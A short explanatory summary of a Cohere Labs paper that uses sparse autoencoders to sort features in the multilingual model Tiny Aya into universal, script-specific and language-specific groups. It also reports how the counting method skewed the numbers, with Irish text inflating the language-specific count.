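Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* studies the lab's small model Tiny Aya, which was built to cover more than 70 languages. The paper uses SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on balanced text in 61 languages, and sorts the features by how their activity is spread over languages and scripts. It classes about 76% as universal, 6% as specific to a script, 1.4% as specific to a language and the rest as mixed.

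The 76% figure can't be applied to Gemma or Llama, because Tiny Aya and its SAEs were trained on much more balanced text and the analysis covers only layer 28 of 36. A feature counts as "universal" here if its activity is spread widely across scripts, even if it isn't active in all 61 languages or its effect differs between them. When the researchers sorted the features, about 140 were active per token, compared with the training setting of 64. They warn that this may have moved some weakly active features into the universal group.

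The number of language-specific features depended heavily on how Cohere Labs counted them, even with the same model and dictionary. Irish text activated about 645 features per token, compared with 143 for English. Cohere Labs first called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its activity was in one language, and 752 of the 941 features that qualified were Irish. After the researchers gave every language equal weight, the total fell to 226, of which 93 were Irish.
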